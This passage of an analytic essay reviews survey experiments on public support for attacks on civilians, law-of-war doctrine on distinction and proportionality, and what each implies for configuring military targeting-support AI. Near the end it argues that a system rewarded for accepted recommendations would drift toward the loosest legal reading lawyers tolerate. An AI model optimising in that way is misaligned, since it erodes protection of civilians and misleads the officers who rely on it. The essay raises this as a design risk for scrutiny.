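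About 80% of respondents agreed, somewhat or strongly, that targeting civilians is always wrong, while 10% disagreed and 10% were unsure. But 46% of the people who had just considered that statement then chose the strike. Even if everyone who disagreed or was unsure chose it, they would make up only 20% of the group. At least another 26% must have agreed that targeting civilians is always wrong and then, a few minutes later, preferred to attack 100,000 of them. Those who agreed strongly were much less likely to do so, which suggests that many who chose "somewhat agree" did so out of politeness.

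Preference for the strike also varied with knowledge of the law. About 80% of respondents knew that international law prohibits attacks on civilians, and 45% of them preferred the strike, compared with 72% of those who got this wrong. Carpenter and Montgomery stress this large difference, but the 45% deserves as much attention because these respondents knew the bombing would be a war crime and still preferred it.

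In Duck of Minerva's *Americans Oppose Killing Civilians. Reports Saying Otherwise Are Wrong* (2019), Carpenter reports that the share of vengeful explanations fell by half, to 6%, when people could answer as they liked. The same post is less convincing about a survey on North Korea by Sagan's team. Carpenter counts the 77% who opposed a strike there as opponents of killing civilians, but they could have opposed it for reasons unrelated to noncombatant immunity, since the strike was preventive and would also have killed South Koreans.

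In their reply, *Does the Noncombatant Immunity Norm Have Stopping Power?*, Sagan and Valentino stand by their conclusion, including its conditions about provocation and soldiers' lives. They also note that they had found the level of support deeply troubling and had called for research on ways to reduce it. Asking a question about ethics, which cut support by 11 points, seems to be one such way. The two teams' data conflict less than their headline claims do, and both teams want to strengthen the norm, according to a summary of the exchange.

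Much of the conditional claim holds. When the story offers two options and doesn't mention law or morality, most Americans choose the bombing, as Carpenter and Montgomery also found. But this doesn't show what Americans would accept in general, because the majority disappears once people consider the ethics or can propose something else. Carpenter and Montgomery also go too far when they predict that a majority would probably oppose such a bombing in a real war. They reason that generals, human rights groups and journalists would bring up the Geneva Conventions, as their survey did. Perhaps they would, but the public would hear other arguments too.

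### Surveys that change what people believe about the law

In 2020, Carpenter, Montgomery and Nylen's *Breaking Bad?* examined how the survey itself influences respondents. Before presenting the Iran story, the researchers asked some people whether bombing civilians is legal. They asked others afterwards, and those people were much more likely to call it legal. The researchers conclude that merely asking people to express a preference about a war crime damages their understanding of what the law and ethics require of the United States.

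Two explanations seem plausible. Readers may assume that generals would not offer a president an illegal option, so any option on the list must be allowed. Or they may choose the strike first and then adjust their view of the law to fit. If the second explanation is even partly right, it weakens the comparison between the 72% and the 45%, because support for the bombing may lead some people to believe it is legal, as well as the reverse. Even a seemingly factual belief about the Geneva Conventions depends partly on the context in which someone asks about it.

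The same work found that telling people about earlier survey results can inflate support for war crimes. Scholars and journalists therefore have reason to report such results carefully, because a headline saying that most Americans would bomb a city may lead more Americans to support bombing one.

### What a conjoint experiment adds

The Iran story changes one or two facts and asks for one decision. That makes it good at showing which side wins a particular dilemma, but poor at showing how much each consideration weighs. Dill and Schubiger used a conjoint experiment to measure the weights. In August 2017 they asked 3,000 Americans to imagine that the United States had invaded a fictional country called Esor, which harboured terrorists. Each person then saw five pairs of possible attacks. A computer drew every feature of every attack at random:

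- the target, which was a military commander, a civilian member of the government, a power plant serving a military base, a power plant serving homes, or a radio station;
- the attack's contribution to victory, from insignificant to crucial;
- the expected number of civilian deaths, from about zero to about 2,000;
- what those civilians did for Esor's war, from nothing, through producing food for the troops, to working in munitions factories.

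The respondent picked one attack from each pair and also rated both. Because chance alone decides which features occur together, attacks on military power plants resemble attacks on civilian officials, on average, in everything except the target. If people chose 55% of the former and 45% of the latter, the ten-point difference would be the effect of the target. Written out, the effect of a feature is

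average over all other features of [P(chosen, given a military target) − P(chosen, given a civilian target)],

where P is the probability that a respondent picks the attack. Political scientists call this the average marginal component effect. It does not say how many people hold a view. Ten points might mean that nearly everyone leans slightly towards military targets, or that a small group refuses civilian targets every time while the rest don't care. For the question of whether the public has a firm rule against attacking civilians, that is a serious limitation.

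The results look much more law-abiding than those from Mashhad. Compared with an attack on a civilian member of the government, people were 7.5 points more likely to choose an attack on a military commander and 10 points more likely to choose one on a military power plant. An attack expected to kill 2,000 civilians lost 31 points against one expected to kill almost nobody. A crucial contribution to victory added about 20. In the choices, it made no difference whether the civilians at risk worked in munitions factories or did nothing for the war, which is how the law treats them and not how a revisionist would. (In the ratings, a vital contribution made an attack slightly more acceptable, by 2 points.)

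Dill and Schubiger also varied the reason for the invasion. Some people read that the terrorists were about to attack the United States, others read that there was no sign of a threat, and a control group read neither. People supported the invasion more when the threat was imminent, but the reason for it hardly changed how they weighed targets and deaths. The law also treats the reason for a war separately from how it is fought. The survey did not tell respondents about the law, and most knew little about it. At the end, 45% said they knew that laws of war existed but not what they required, 26% said they knew a little about them, and 22% said they had never heard of them. This is compatible with Carpenter and Montgomery's survey, in which 80% knew that attacks on civilians are illegal, because that central prohibition is well known and fairly easy to guess even though the details are obscure.

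Proportionality is the exception. If people applied that rule, they would object less to civilian deaths the more an attack contributed to victory. Dill and Schubiger found no clear sign of this. People disliked 2,000 deaths about as much when the attack was crucial as when it was pointless. In Sagan and Valentino's village experiment, however, support for the deadlier strike did fall when the Taliban leaders were unimportant, so the evidence is mixed.

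Dill and Schubiger call these preferences "remarkably consistent" with the law, which is too generous about distinction. The law makes a military target a condition of any attack. The respondents treated it as an advantage, worth about half as much as a crucial contribution to victory. On these averages, they would prefer an attack that killed a civilian official and helped decide the war to one that hit a military power plant to no purpose, if both killed the same number of bystanders. Dill and Schubiger acknowledge that respondents did not give the target the overriding importance the law requires. Their evidence shows a widespread tendency to prefer lawful attacks, but other considerations can outweigh it.

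### Why both results can be true

Respondents gave more weight to American soldiers' lives than to those of foreign civilians. Dill and Schubiger left American military casualties out of the choices between attacks, since air strikes planned in advance rarely put soldiers in danger, but included them when people compared five pairs of overall strategies for the war. Raising expected American military casualties from 200 to 200,000 reduced support for a strategy by 32.5 points, the largest effect of any feature. Three million casualties among Esor's civilians reduced support by about 20 points, roughly as much as 20,000 among American troops. Taken literally, this means respondents treated one American military casualty as equivalent to about 150 foreign civilian casualties.

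The rate should not be taken literally, because each casualty scale rose in tenfold steps, from 3,000 to 3 million for civilians and from 200 to 200,000 for American troops, and people may have reacted to "high" and "very high" while paying little attention to the numbers. Still, in the Iran story only five civilians would die for each soldier saved, or a hundred in the deadlier version, and someone whose choices fit the pattern in Esor would quite likely accept either trade.

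The two experiments test different things. The conjoint study shows that civilian deaths and civilian targets reliably count against an attack. The Iran story shows what happens when respondents must weigh them against something that matters more to them. Concern for civilians can therefore influence every choice without deciding the most important one. The strategies specified how many civilians would suffer, but not whether anyone would attack them deliberately. They show that respondents put soldiers' safety above protecting civilians from harm, but the Iran story is still the better evidence that they put it above the ban on deliberate attacks.

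Concern for soldiers' lives cannot explain every result, however, because no American soldier was at risk when most respondents chose to bomb the Afghan villagers' homes for a better chance of destroying the chemical weapons plant. The survey design probably mattered too. In Esor, the first line of each option named the target, so respondents who picked the civilian official could hardly overlook whom they were targeting. In the village story, the stated target was always the plant, and the deliberate killing accompanied the attack on it.

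Roblin's finding that people object more to intended deaths fits the preference for military targets in Esor but not the village result, which may have another explanation. *Too brutal for war* (Allison, Herzog and Sukin, 2026) cites research by Traven and colleagues showing that Americans tend to assume heavy collateral damage was intentional. If so, some people who read that 500 villagers would die as a side effect may not have believed the deaths were unintended, and the two versions of the story would have seemed more alike to them than they were. The law treats the number of deaths and the attacker's aim as separate matters, but ordinary people seem to infer the aim from the number.

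### When nothing American is at stake

Allison and his co-authors ran their own conjoint experiment in January 2023. They asked 1,046 Americans to choose between strikes on a Chinese or Russian factory making weapons for warships in a conflict with Japan. The strikes varied in weapon, chance of success (65% or 95%), and whether they would kill "some", "many" or "a massive amount of" people. The number of deaths affected respondents' answers most. They approved of 31.5% of the least deadly strikes and 16.3% of the deadliest. They were 23 percentage points more likely to choose a strike with few deaths and a 65% chance of success than one with massive deaths and a 95% chance.

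That is close to the reverse of the choice most people made about the Afghan village. The gain in effectiveness was smaller here, 30 points compared with 45, and describing the toll in words may have numbed people less than large figures do. The experiment provides limited evidence about civilians because its descriptions mention only "people". It also does not test distinction, since a factory making weapons for warships is a military target in every version.

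People chose only 32.7% of the nuclear strikes they saw, and when a nuclear strike had the better odds, they still chose the non-nuclear alternative 76% of the time. Allison and colleagues suggest several reasons why this differs from earlier work, including the wider choice of weapons and an enemy who could retaliate in kind. Another difference is that their strike descriptions gave no figure for American losses. The type of weapon also changed how people responded to deaths. Raising the number of deaths from some to massive lowered approval of a conventional strike by 0.7 points on a five-point scale, but lowered approval of a nuclear strike by only 0.3, perhaps because people already assumed that a nuclear weapon would kill a great many. People can therefore judge harm by the type of weapon even when the survey tells them how much harm a strike would do.

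Some preferences do look like principles rather than calculations. *A Matter of Principle* (Dill, Myers and Schubiger, 2026) asked 3,360 Americans about sending forces to rescue a minority from ethnic cleansing. The minority's consent raised support about as much as a higher chance of success did. If consent mattered only as a sign that the intervention would go well, it should have mattered less when no harm was expected and more when the risks were high. But it mattered even when no harm was expected, and its effect did not grow with the risks. The effect was similar across parties, races and genders. Dill and colleagues reasonably conclude that the American public is not merely prudent about war. But the study varied only consent, the chance of success, and harm to the minority and to bystanders. As in the choices between attacks on Esor, respondents did not have to weigh the principle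 against the lives of American soldiers.

People also show respect for the law when they judge foreigners. In a 2019 survey experiment, about 6,000 people in the United States, Britain and France read about a foreign army and the rebels it was fighting. On a scale from 0 to 1, approval of each side was roughly 0.55 to 0.60 when respondents read that it was following the laws of war, and 0.35 to 0.40 when they read that it was violating them. A smaller American survey in 2024 found the same pattern, with a stronger effect when the conflict involved American interests. Respondents had first read an explanation of what the laws of war were for, and they gained nothing from violations. Holding a foreign army to the rules under those conditions is much easier than holding one's own army to them.

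### What political leaders can change

Carpenter and Montgomery's optimism depends on who speaks during a war and whom the public believes. *Motive* (Gift, 2025), a chapter of a book on Donald Trump and the law of war, reports experiments on 1,259 Americans in the days before the 2020 election. One tested support for waterboarding, a form of torture by simulated drowning. Some respondents watched a clip of Trump endorsing it in a 2016 debate, some watched the same clip with Fox News branding, and some watched Barack Obama condemning it. Among respondents who saw no clip, conservatives averaged 4.3 on a seven-point scale of support and liberals averaged 2.8. Trump's words raised conservatives' support by about three-quarters of a point, and by more than a point with the Fox News branding. His words did not change liberals' support, and Obama's had no significant effect on any group.

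This experiment casts some doubt on the hope that public debate will pull opinion towards the law. Trump's attack on a legal restraint shifted opinion on his own side, while Obama's defence of one persuaded nobody. The evidence is limited, though, because torturing a captured terrorist differs from bombing a city, people had argued about waterboarding for years, and Obama was out of office while Trump was president. A Republican general defending the Geneva Conventions might have been more persuasive.

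Gift's other experiments help show which answers are easy to move. He asked whether soldiers should be free to use maximum firepower against enemy forces. Agreement fell by about 1 point among liberals and 1.6 among conservatives when the question added that this would significantly increase civilian casualties. Agreement recovered only partly when the question also said that the firepower would save American soldiers. So concern for soldiers does not always outweigh concern for civilians. Civilian casualties affected answers more in this experiment, where the question gave no figures and did not describe an army of 20,000 about to die.

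He also asked whether the United States should sometimes ignore the Geneva Conventions, after telling all respondents that the conventions protect civilians. Conservatives were more willing to do so than liberals, but on average both groups opposed it in every version of the question. Neither the prospect of more civilian deaths nor the promise of a quicker victory had a clear effect. People seem to support a rule fairly steadily when the question names it, but less steadily when the question leaves the rule unnamed and gives the benefit of breaking it as a number.

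### How large the gap is, and how firm

Bombing Mashhad would be illegal, so everyone who chooses the strike departs from the law. In American surveys about a conventional raid, that share has ranged from 34% to 67%. Wording alone accounts for at least half of that range, since it moved support by 23 points within a single study by Carpenter and Montgomery. Whether a majority of Americans would accept the bombing therefore depends on how the question is asked. There is much stronger evidence that a large minority would accept it. About a third chose it when they could answer in their own words and pick any alternative, and Slovic and his co-authors found in 2019 that about a third approved of a nuclear version, using a different sample and scale.

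The direction of people's preferences is more stable than the level. People count civilian deaths against an attack and prefer military targets when the choice is put plainly, but they relax both preferences considerably to protect their own soldiers. For ordinary air strikes that endanger no Americans, the gap between public opinion and the law is probably small on the choice of target and harder to estimate on proportionality. The gap is widest when soldiers' lives depend on killing civilians. Most of this evidence is American, and Israeli and British respondents answered similar questions differently enough that the American figures can't be assumed to hold elsewhere.

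Very little of the survey evidence concerns judgement after reflection. The closest the Iran surveys come is a question about ethics that people answered just before reading the story. It lowered support by 11 points, but it is impossible to say whether that drop would last a week or survive a president arguing the other way. No one gave respondents the case for each side and time to discuss it, so it is still unknown what Americans would decide about Mashhad after doing so.

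## Legal doctrine as the standard

Carpenter and Montgomery shifted support for bombing Mashhad by 23 points by changing how they asked about it. The text of Article 51 of Additional Protocol I is fixed, which makes it a very attractive standard for anyone who has to configure a targeting-support system before a war starts.

The case for aligning military AI with the law of war has four premises. The law already binds the state that would use the system. It is public, and the same rules bind the enemy. It protects people who cannot vote in the attacking state. Armed forces can teach it, audit compliance with it and enforce it. All four premises are true to some degree, but they support the ban on attacking civilians much better than they support the limit on collateral deaths.

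### How far the four premises hold

An international court can try a general only for breaking the law. Stanislav Galić commanded the Bosnian Serb forces around Sarajevo for almost two years of the siege, and the United Nations tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) convicted him over a long campaign of sniping and shelling against the city's inhabitants. In *Prosecutor v. Stanislav Galić* (2003), the judges confirmed that anyone who breaks the ban on attacking civilians is criminally responsible as an individual. A government that trained its software to a looser standard than the law would be building a tool for committing crimes.

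That is a good reason for the law to limit what a system may recommend, but not for the system to recommend whatever is lawful. The law permits a commander to destroy a full ammunition depot even if doing so kills a few people next door, but it doesn't require him to, and an army can set itself a stricter limit without breaking any rule.

The second premise holds for the text of the law. Anyone can read it, including the people under attack, and a government can accuse its enemy of breaking rules that it accepts itself. An attacker also cannot drop the rules because the enemy breaks them. Galić's defence argued that each side has a duty to keep civilians away from its military positions. The judges agreed, but held that an attacker must follow the rules of distinction and proportionality even when the other side fails in that duty. Software's harm estimates should therefore still include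 people whom the enemy uses as cover.

People can still interpret the same treaty differently. JURIST's *Gaza Exposes the Limits and Dangers of IHL’s Proportionality Rule* (2025) criticises Israeli experts who weighed civilian harm against "the survival of the state". The treaty requires attackers to weigh the harm from one attack against the concrete and direct advantage of that attack, such as destroying a tank. JURIST rightly calls the experts' reading a severe misapplication. If every attack is weighed against the survival of a nation, almost no number of deaths is excessive and the rule stops restraining anyone. Yet a developer could build that reading into a system and sincerely describe it as compliant with the law.

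The third premise is the law's main advantage over popular preference. Nobody asked the people of Mashhad whether 100,000 of them should die to save 20,000 American soldiers, and Dill and Schubiger's respondents treated one American military casualty as equivalent to about 150 foreign civilian casualties. The law does not allow civilians' lives to count for less because of their nationality. But it gives foreign civilians much less protection from attacks on a nearby target than from attacks aimed at them.

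Enforcement is the weakest premise. *The Prosecutor v. Stanislav Galic* (2003), the ICTY's digest of the case, records a two-year trial with 171 witnesses and 1,268 exhibits. The judgment came more than nine years after Galić gave up his command, and his was a flagrant case. Cases over collateral deaths seldom reach trial. A committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia for the ICTY prosecutor put the civilian dead at about 500, in a campaign of 10,484 strike sorties, and did not recommend investigating any incident. In one incident, a guided bomb aimed at a railway bridge hit a passenger train that had appeared at the last instant. The crew then fired a second bomb at the other end of the bridge and hit the train again. The two strikes killed at least ten people.

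Armies mostly handle the daily enforcement of the laws of war themselves, and software might help. The legal test depends on what the attacker expected before the attack. Investigators usually have to reconstruct that from memories and scattered papers, but a targeting-support system could save its harm estimate along with the time and the data behind it. If the system regularly underestimates deaths, however, the same record could also shield an officer, who could cite its estimate in his defense.

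### Where the law gives an answer

Lawyers separate rules from standards. A rule, such as a speed limit, settles in advance what a driver may do, while a standard, such as "drive with reasonable care," requires someone to judge each case. The law-of-war principle of distinction is close to a rule because it requires attackers to target only combatants and military objectives.

Judges have disagreed even about how to define the crime of attacking civilians. In two ICTY cases, Blaškić and Kordić, they defined it as targeting civilians when military necessity did not justify it, which suggests that necessity sometimes might. The judges in the later Galić case rejected that wording, writing that Article 51 "does not mention any exceptions", including for military necessity. A developer can implement the Galić rule as a hard constraint, so that the system discards any plan to attack civilians,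 such as the bombing of Mashhad, before it compares the benefits of the remaining plans. But if a model learned the law from court judgments, its training data would include both wordings, and somebody would have to make sure it learned the one from Galić.

Applying the rule still requires facts, which are uncertain in war. The Galić judges listed clothing, activity, age and sex among the factors that may help show whether a person is a civilian, and held that a few fighters in a crowd do not change its civilian character. They took the presumption of civilian status to mean that nobody should attack a person unless it is reasonable, on the information available, to believe he is a combatant.

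At a criminal trial, the accused gets the benefit of the doubt, so the prosecution must show that a reasonable person could not have believed the victim was a combatant. That standard is proper in a courtroom but would be badly wrong for a targeting system. Soldiers must hold fire when in doubt, but a model trained on court verdicts would learn to accept any strike that could not be proved a crime.

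Treaties also don't specify how likely it must be that someone is a fighter for that belief to be reasonable. A human soldier never had to name a percentage, but a programmer does. Suppose a program labels 10,000 men as fighters, each with 90% confidence, and that its confidence is accurate. About 1,000 of them are civilians, and the law doesn't settle whether a 90% chance is enough.

There are also disputes about which objects are lawful targets. The NATO committee cites W. Hays Parks, a senior American military lawyer, who thought the Protocol's definition of a military objective too narrow because it gives little weight to industries that sustain a war, such as exports. Others had complained that the 1991 bombing of Iraq did too much lasting damage to the economy civilians depended on, even though it was aimed at targets within the definition. The committee thought that a broadcasting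 station spreading propaganda to support the war was not a lawful target for that reason alone, but that one inciting crimes, as in Rwanda, was. Anyone who lists target types in a system's database takes a side in these disputes. But the disputes are about borderline cases, and none concerns an attack on a city's inhabitants.

### The reasonable commander

Proportionality is a standard in the lawyers' sense, and the committee was candid about how little it settles. "The main problem", it wrote, is not whether the principle exists but what it means. Its easy cases are very easy. An army may not bomb a refugee camp because the people there knit socks for soldiers, and it may bomb an ammunition dump although a farmer is ploughing nearby. Between these lie most of the decisions anyone needs help with, and for those the committee listed four unresolved questions:

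- how much value to give the military advantage and how much the harm to civilians;
- what to include in either total;
- over what time and area to measure them;
- how much danger a commander must accept for his own forces in order to spare civilians.

The committee left the weighing to "the reasonable military commander". It admitted that a human rights lawyer and an experienced combat commander would probably weigh things differently, and that commanders from different armies would not always agree in close cases. It still expected commanders to agree in many cases that the harm was clearly disproportionate.

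Three years later, the Galić judges asked instead whether "a reasonably well-informed person" in the attacker's position, making reasonable use of the information he had, could have expected excessive civilian casualties. The two tests overlap, but the committee's relies more on the values of a profession, so a developer who adopted it would collect officers' judgements. The judges' test puts more weight on information, and software changes what information an officer has. If an officer has a program that shows forty families living above the depot and never looks at it, he will find it hard to argue that he made reasonable use of the information available to him.

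The judges applied their test to a shelling in which half of the victims were soldiers, and still found that the attacker should have expected excessive harm to civilians. So killing one soldier for each civilian is not automatically acceptable, but the case does not set any other ratio.

The legal test depends on the expected results of a strike, not the actual ones. Records of deaths in past strikes can therefore train a system to predict deaths but not to identify lawful strikes, because a reckless attack can by chance kill fewer people than a careful one.

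### What happens when experts apply the test

If reasonable commanders mostly agreed, a developer could collect their judgements and train a system to imitate them. *Unreliable Protection* (De Wijze, Statman and colleagues, 2020) tested whether they agree. According to the Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals*, 289 scholars of law and military ethics from 11 countries, 234 American and Israeli officers, and 960 American citizens each read two wartime scenarios and judged how many collateral deaths would be legitimate.

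The researchers looked for convergence (whether experts gave similar answers), sensitivity (whether answers changed, as they should, when a relevant fact such as the target's value changed), and robustness (resistance to bias). Scholars and officers understood the principle in the abstract and did well on sensitivity, but laypeople did not do well on sensitivity. Neither the scholars nor the officers converged to a reasonable degree, however, and De Wijze and colleagues conclude that the rule does not reliably protect civilians even when armies sincerely try to follow it.

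Nationality mattered too. The level of agreement differed considerably between Americans and non-Americans, among both academics and officers, and Israeli officers tolerated fewer civilian deaths than American officers did. In surveys of the general public, by contrast, Israelis were the most hawkish of four nations and the most inclined to put their own soldiers first. The surveys asked different questions, so the results don't contradict each other, but a country's polls are not a safe guide to its army's standards.

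Two short scenarios are a narrow test. The participants judged alone, while a real targeting staff has intelligence officers, a lawyer and a shared doctrine, which might make answers more similar. These influences might also lead everyone in one headquarters to agree on a figure that another headquarters would reject.

Raanan Sulitzeanu-Kenan, one of the researchers, describes the missing piece as a coefficient. In symbols, a strike passes the test if

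D ≤ k × M,

where D is the expected number of civilian deaths, M is the military value of the target, and k is the number of deaths that one unit of value can justify. The experts agreed about the direction of the relationship: more deaths make a strike harder to justify, and a better target makes it easier. They did not agree on k. As the Israel Democracy Institute reports, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and his colleagues had hoped the experts would supply that number, and they could not. M is hardly firmer, since nobody has a natural unit for the value of killing a commander.

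### What this means for training data

Suppose half of a group of experts would accept up to 5 civilian deaths to kill a certain commander, and the other half up to 50. (These figures are invented.) A developer who averages them gets 27.5, a limit that half the experts consider unlawful and the other half needlessly strict. If the developer takes the majority view instead, adding a single expert could decide whether the limit is 5 or 50. Collecting more labels removes careless errors but doesn't resolve the disagreement. The finished system would give an officer one confident answer, with no sign that the experts who labeled its training data were split.

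The choice of labellers therefore matters as much as how well they label. *Unreliable Protection* suggests that a system trained by American officers would tolerate more deaths than one trained by Israeli officers, even with both groups applying the same rule in good faith. Labellers' politics may also affect their judgements. In an experiment reported in *Facts, Preferences, and Doctrine* (2016), 331 lawyers and legal academics judged whether targeted killings of terrorists were proportionate. Their judgements responded to the relevant facts, but also correlated strongly with their ideological preferences. They seem to have read the case correctly and then weighed it differently, with no sign that they twisted the facts to suit their politics.

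Giving labellers a longer checklist probably won't remove the influence of their values, because the final step is still a value judgement. Since 2006 the Israeli Supreme Court has required that a targeted killing rationally serve its aim, that no less harmful means would do, and that the benefit justify the harm. The treaty rule has traditionally involved only the last of these. The experiment compared a fuller test of this kind with the simple weighing, and the results were much the same.

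Expert labels are still useful. Experts can teach a system which facts count and mark the clear cases at either end, where the NATO committee expected agreement. They can also compare two strikes on the same target, because everyone who understands the rule prefers the one that kills fewer people if the gain is equal. But they cannot supply the dividing line in the middle. If a system needs one, a responsible official has to choose it and be named as the person who chose it, rather than let it depend on which experts happened to label the cases.

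Amichai Cohen, a law professor at the Israel Democracy Institute, thinks armies should concentrate on the process before an attack and on investigating civilian harm afterwards, since nobody can agree on a number. *In Bello Proportionality* (2022), a philosophical sequel to the experiment, proposes treating proportionality as a matter of virtue ethics, which starts from good character rather than rules or outcomes. This would mean asking what kind of person is deciding and what attitude they have to civilian lives. The proposal fits the figure of the reasonable commander but is awkward for a developer. A program can follow Cohen's process and keep the records his investigations need, but it has no character on which to base a virtuous commander's judgement.

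### Whether the law should track deeper morality

Revisionists object that a system that followed the law perfectly would still help people do terrible things. It would help an aggressor's army kill soldiers who are only defending their homes. It would also treat a conscript as a lawful target, but not the minister who planned the invasion and sent him to fight. Revisionists therefore question whether a machine should be trained on these rules.

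McMahan, in *Laws of War*, accepts that the laws of war can depart from morality but still defends them. He thinks people mostly discover morality but design law for a purpose, so the two can rightly differ. He allows that there might occasionally be reasons of justice to kill a civilian who bears heavy responsibility for an unjust war, but thinks a legal permission to do so would be "disastrous". He expects that aggressors would claim the permission, probably more often than defenders, and that defenders would apply it too broadly. He therefore thinks it is more important to deny the permission to everyone than to grant it to the few who would use it rightly.

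He applies the same reasoning to a harder case, supposing for the sake of argument that it is murder for an aggressor's soldier to kill a defender. He argues that a moral person could still support a law that allows such killings, because allowing a wrong in law is different from committing one to prevent others. A legislator who decides not to punish these killings, he says, creates conditions in which people will violate fewer rights overall. He rightly concedes that this argument needs more explanation. It also applies only to lawmakers, and a person who configures a system for an aggressor is much closer to taking part in the killing.

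Other writers see less of a gap between law and morality. The philosopher Henry Shue argues that war differs so much from ordinary life that its morality consists of the best rules for fighting it. He and Janina Dill, one of the researchers behind the Esor surveys, also stress that soldiers in battle cannot sort the enemy by personal responsibility. McMahan rejects the idea of a special morality for war. He argues that if one existed, whether a killing was murder could depend on the exact moment a conflict became a war, which is hard to believe of basic morality. This is a good argument against Shue's philosophical view, but it changes little about what the law should be, since McMahan also wants civilians to keep their immunity.

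Waldron (2018), in *Deep Morality and the Laws of War*, argues that people must be able to apply the laws of war amid fear, confusion and violence, so these laws need technical features that look arbitrary to a philosopher. He urges the utmost caution in reopening the laws.

Software complicates his argument. A program isn't afraid, and it can combine more information than a platoon leader under fire. If the rules are crude because humans can't apply finer ones, perhaps a machine could apply finer moral distinctions directly and spare the conscript.

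A military AI probably couldn't apply revisionist theory correctly, and McMahan's argument explains why better than Waldron's does. The main obstacle is that no authority over both armies declares whose war is just. The aggressor's system would assume that the aggressor is in the right, because its owners would tell it so, and it would then apply the theory precisely but to the wrong people. Even the just side's system would have to estimate each civilian's personal responsibility from files on their jobs, votes and donations, and the Iran surveys suggest that people are quick to blame civilians for their government. A blunt rule that treats all civilians alike keeps anyone from making that judgment.

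McMahan hopes that law and morality will eventually converge, with the help of new international institutions. Until those institutions exist, the case for keeping revisionist permissions out of targeting software is strong. That case does not extend to revisionist restraint. An officer who thinks his war is unjust can refuse to serve, and McMahan's argument is consistent with a state sparing people it could legally kill.

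### How a lawful reading can become a permissive one

Governments can disagree about how much risk soldiers must accept without any of them clearly breaking the law. NATO pilots spent part of the 1999 campaign above 15,000 feet, where they were safer but might be unable to verify a target with the naked eye. The committee that reviewed the campaign saw nothing inherently unlawful in staying out of range of air defences, as long as commanders took practicable steps to tell military targets from civilian ones. The ICRC devoted a session of its expert meeting on proportionality to whether protecting one's own forces is relevant to the rule at all.

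*Proportionality in Military Force at War's Multiple Levels* (Bohrer and Osiel, 2013) covers the ethical side of this dispute. Asa Kasher and Amos Yadlin, an Israeli philosopher and an Israeli general, put the safety of a state's own soldiers before the safety of foreign civilians outside its control. Avishai Margalit and Michael Walzer replied that soldiers should take as much care around enemy civilians as around their own.

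In software, the dispute is over how to count the soldiers a strike would save. In the survey scenario, artillery would kill 200 Afghan villagers, while a house-to-house assault would kill 5 American soldiers. If a developer counts the soldiers saved as part of the artillery strike's military value, that value rises, and so does the number of permissible civilian deaths. If the developer leaves them out, their safety affects only whether the assault is a "feasible" alternative under the duty of precautions. A lawyer could defend either design, but the choice between them might determine whether the villagers survive.

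Ordinary commercial practice would push a military AI towards permissive readings of the law. Suppose a company trains its system by rewarding recommendations that officers accept and lawyers do not block. A reading that allows more strikes will earn more reward, so the model will drift towards the loosest reading the lawyers tolerate, even if nobody intended it. Training on a ministry's own legal opinions could have a similar effect, since governments write many of those to defend attacks that have already happened.

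The reply is that human legal advisers face the same pressure, and that software at least has a version people can inspect. An army can fix its reading of the law in advance, write it down, and test each update against the same set of cases to see whether the reading has changed. This is a fair reply, but it holds only if the army does these things and the people who check for changes are not the people who want more targets.

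Speed raises a further problem that reviewing cases one at a time won't catch. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) warns that some actions are harmless when humans take them but harmful when AI systems take them at superhuman speed or scale. Its example is manipulating financial markets, but targeting fits too. A staff that used to find ten borderline targets in a month might now find a thousand. In the Kupreškić case of 2000, ICTY judges suggested that a long series of attacks of uncertain legality might be unlawful taken together, even if no single one clearly was. The NATO committee disagreed that lawful attacks could become a crime merely by adding up. It understood the judges to mean an overall comparison of the victims with the campaign's goals, and found the practical effect of this unclear.

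As JURIST correctly argues about Gaza, proportionality applies to each attack and not to the war as a whole, so a government can't excuse one strike by appealing to national survival. The drawback is that the rule sets no clear limit on total civilian deaths. A system could judge each strike proportionate and still help to kill more civilians than any commander would have approved in a single decision.

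### AI designed to refuse unlawful orders

Proposals to make AI systems follow the law have multiplied since 2025. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) calls the field legal alignment and discusses why, or whether, AI agents should obey the law. O'Keefe and colleagues give the best-developed answer, which *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) restates and examines. They want advanced AI agents to refuse illegal actions even when those actions would serve the people they work for. The idea comes from the law of agency, which governs anyone who acts on another's behalf. A human agent keeps his own duty to obey the law, so that an employer cannot profit by having someone else do the harm. O'Keefe and colleagues think AI agents should be bound in the same way.

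Armies already expect something like this of soldiers, who must refuse manifestly unlawful orders. A law-following system would refuse to plan the bombing of Mashhad, whoever gave the order and however many soldiers the bombing would save. A targeting-support system only advises, so officers could still draw up the plan by hand after it refused, but they would have to do so knowingly.

*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* notes that legal concepts which depend on a person's state of mind, such as intent, do not transfer easily to machines. This is a problem for distinction, which depends on what the attacker is aiming at. A developer can partly avoid the problem by examining the plan instead of the program, and asking whether the strike would still be worth making if every civilian had left. Bombing the depot would pass this test because it would still destroy the ammunition. Bombing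 Mashhad would fail because its purpose is to shock a government by killing the inhabitants. The attack on the villagers' homes would also fail, because it was meant as a signal to their neighbours. A dishonest planner could defeat the test by inventing a military purpose, but it catches the cases that the survey respondents found most tempting.

Human intent also matters. The Galić judges held that an attacker acts "wilfully" if he is reckless, meaning he accepts that he might hit civilians, but that negligence is not enough. An officer who keeps approving a program's targets after learning that it often mistakes civilians for fighters may be closer to recklessness than he thinks.

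Contested orders are much harder, because the rule "refuse what is illegal" doesn't settle what to do when competent lawyers disagree about what is illegal, as they usually will about proportionality. A system that refused whenever any expert objected would refuse a large share of ordinary strikes, and officers would stop using it. A system that complied whenever any lawyer could defend the order would end up adopting the most permissive reading of the law. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* raises the related question of how to get AI systems to obey the spirit of the law as well as the letter, and suggests that resolving some of the difficulties may require amending the law.

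A more modest design would refuse clear violations and, in disputed cases, show the officer the expected deaths, the less harmful alternatives and the extent of expert disagreement, without judging whether the attack is proportionate. This gives up some of the law's appeal as a standard, since two officers looking at the same screen may decide differently. But officers would differ anyway, as the experiment with them found, and a verdict would only hide the disagreement. *Superintelligence and Law* quotes the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote that machines in working order are "not merely law abiding; they are embodiments of law". That is a reason for care with proportionality, because whichever reading a developer builds in becomes the law that officers relying on the system actually apply.

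## Professional military ethics as the standard

A commander who may lawfully destroy the full ammunition depot may also choose not to, and armies have their own standards for when he should hold back. Professional military ethics, the standards that armed forces teach and enforce among themselves, covers more than the law. A Marine major's thesis, *The Importance of Combat Ethics Training* (Clark, 2009), lists the lessons that teach Marines how to behave in combat: core values, leadership, martial arts, rules of engagement and the law of war.

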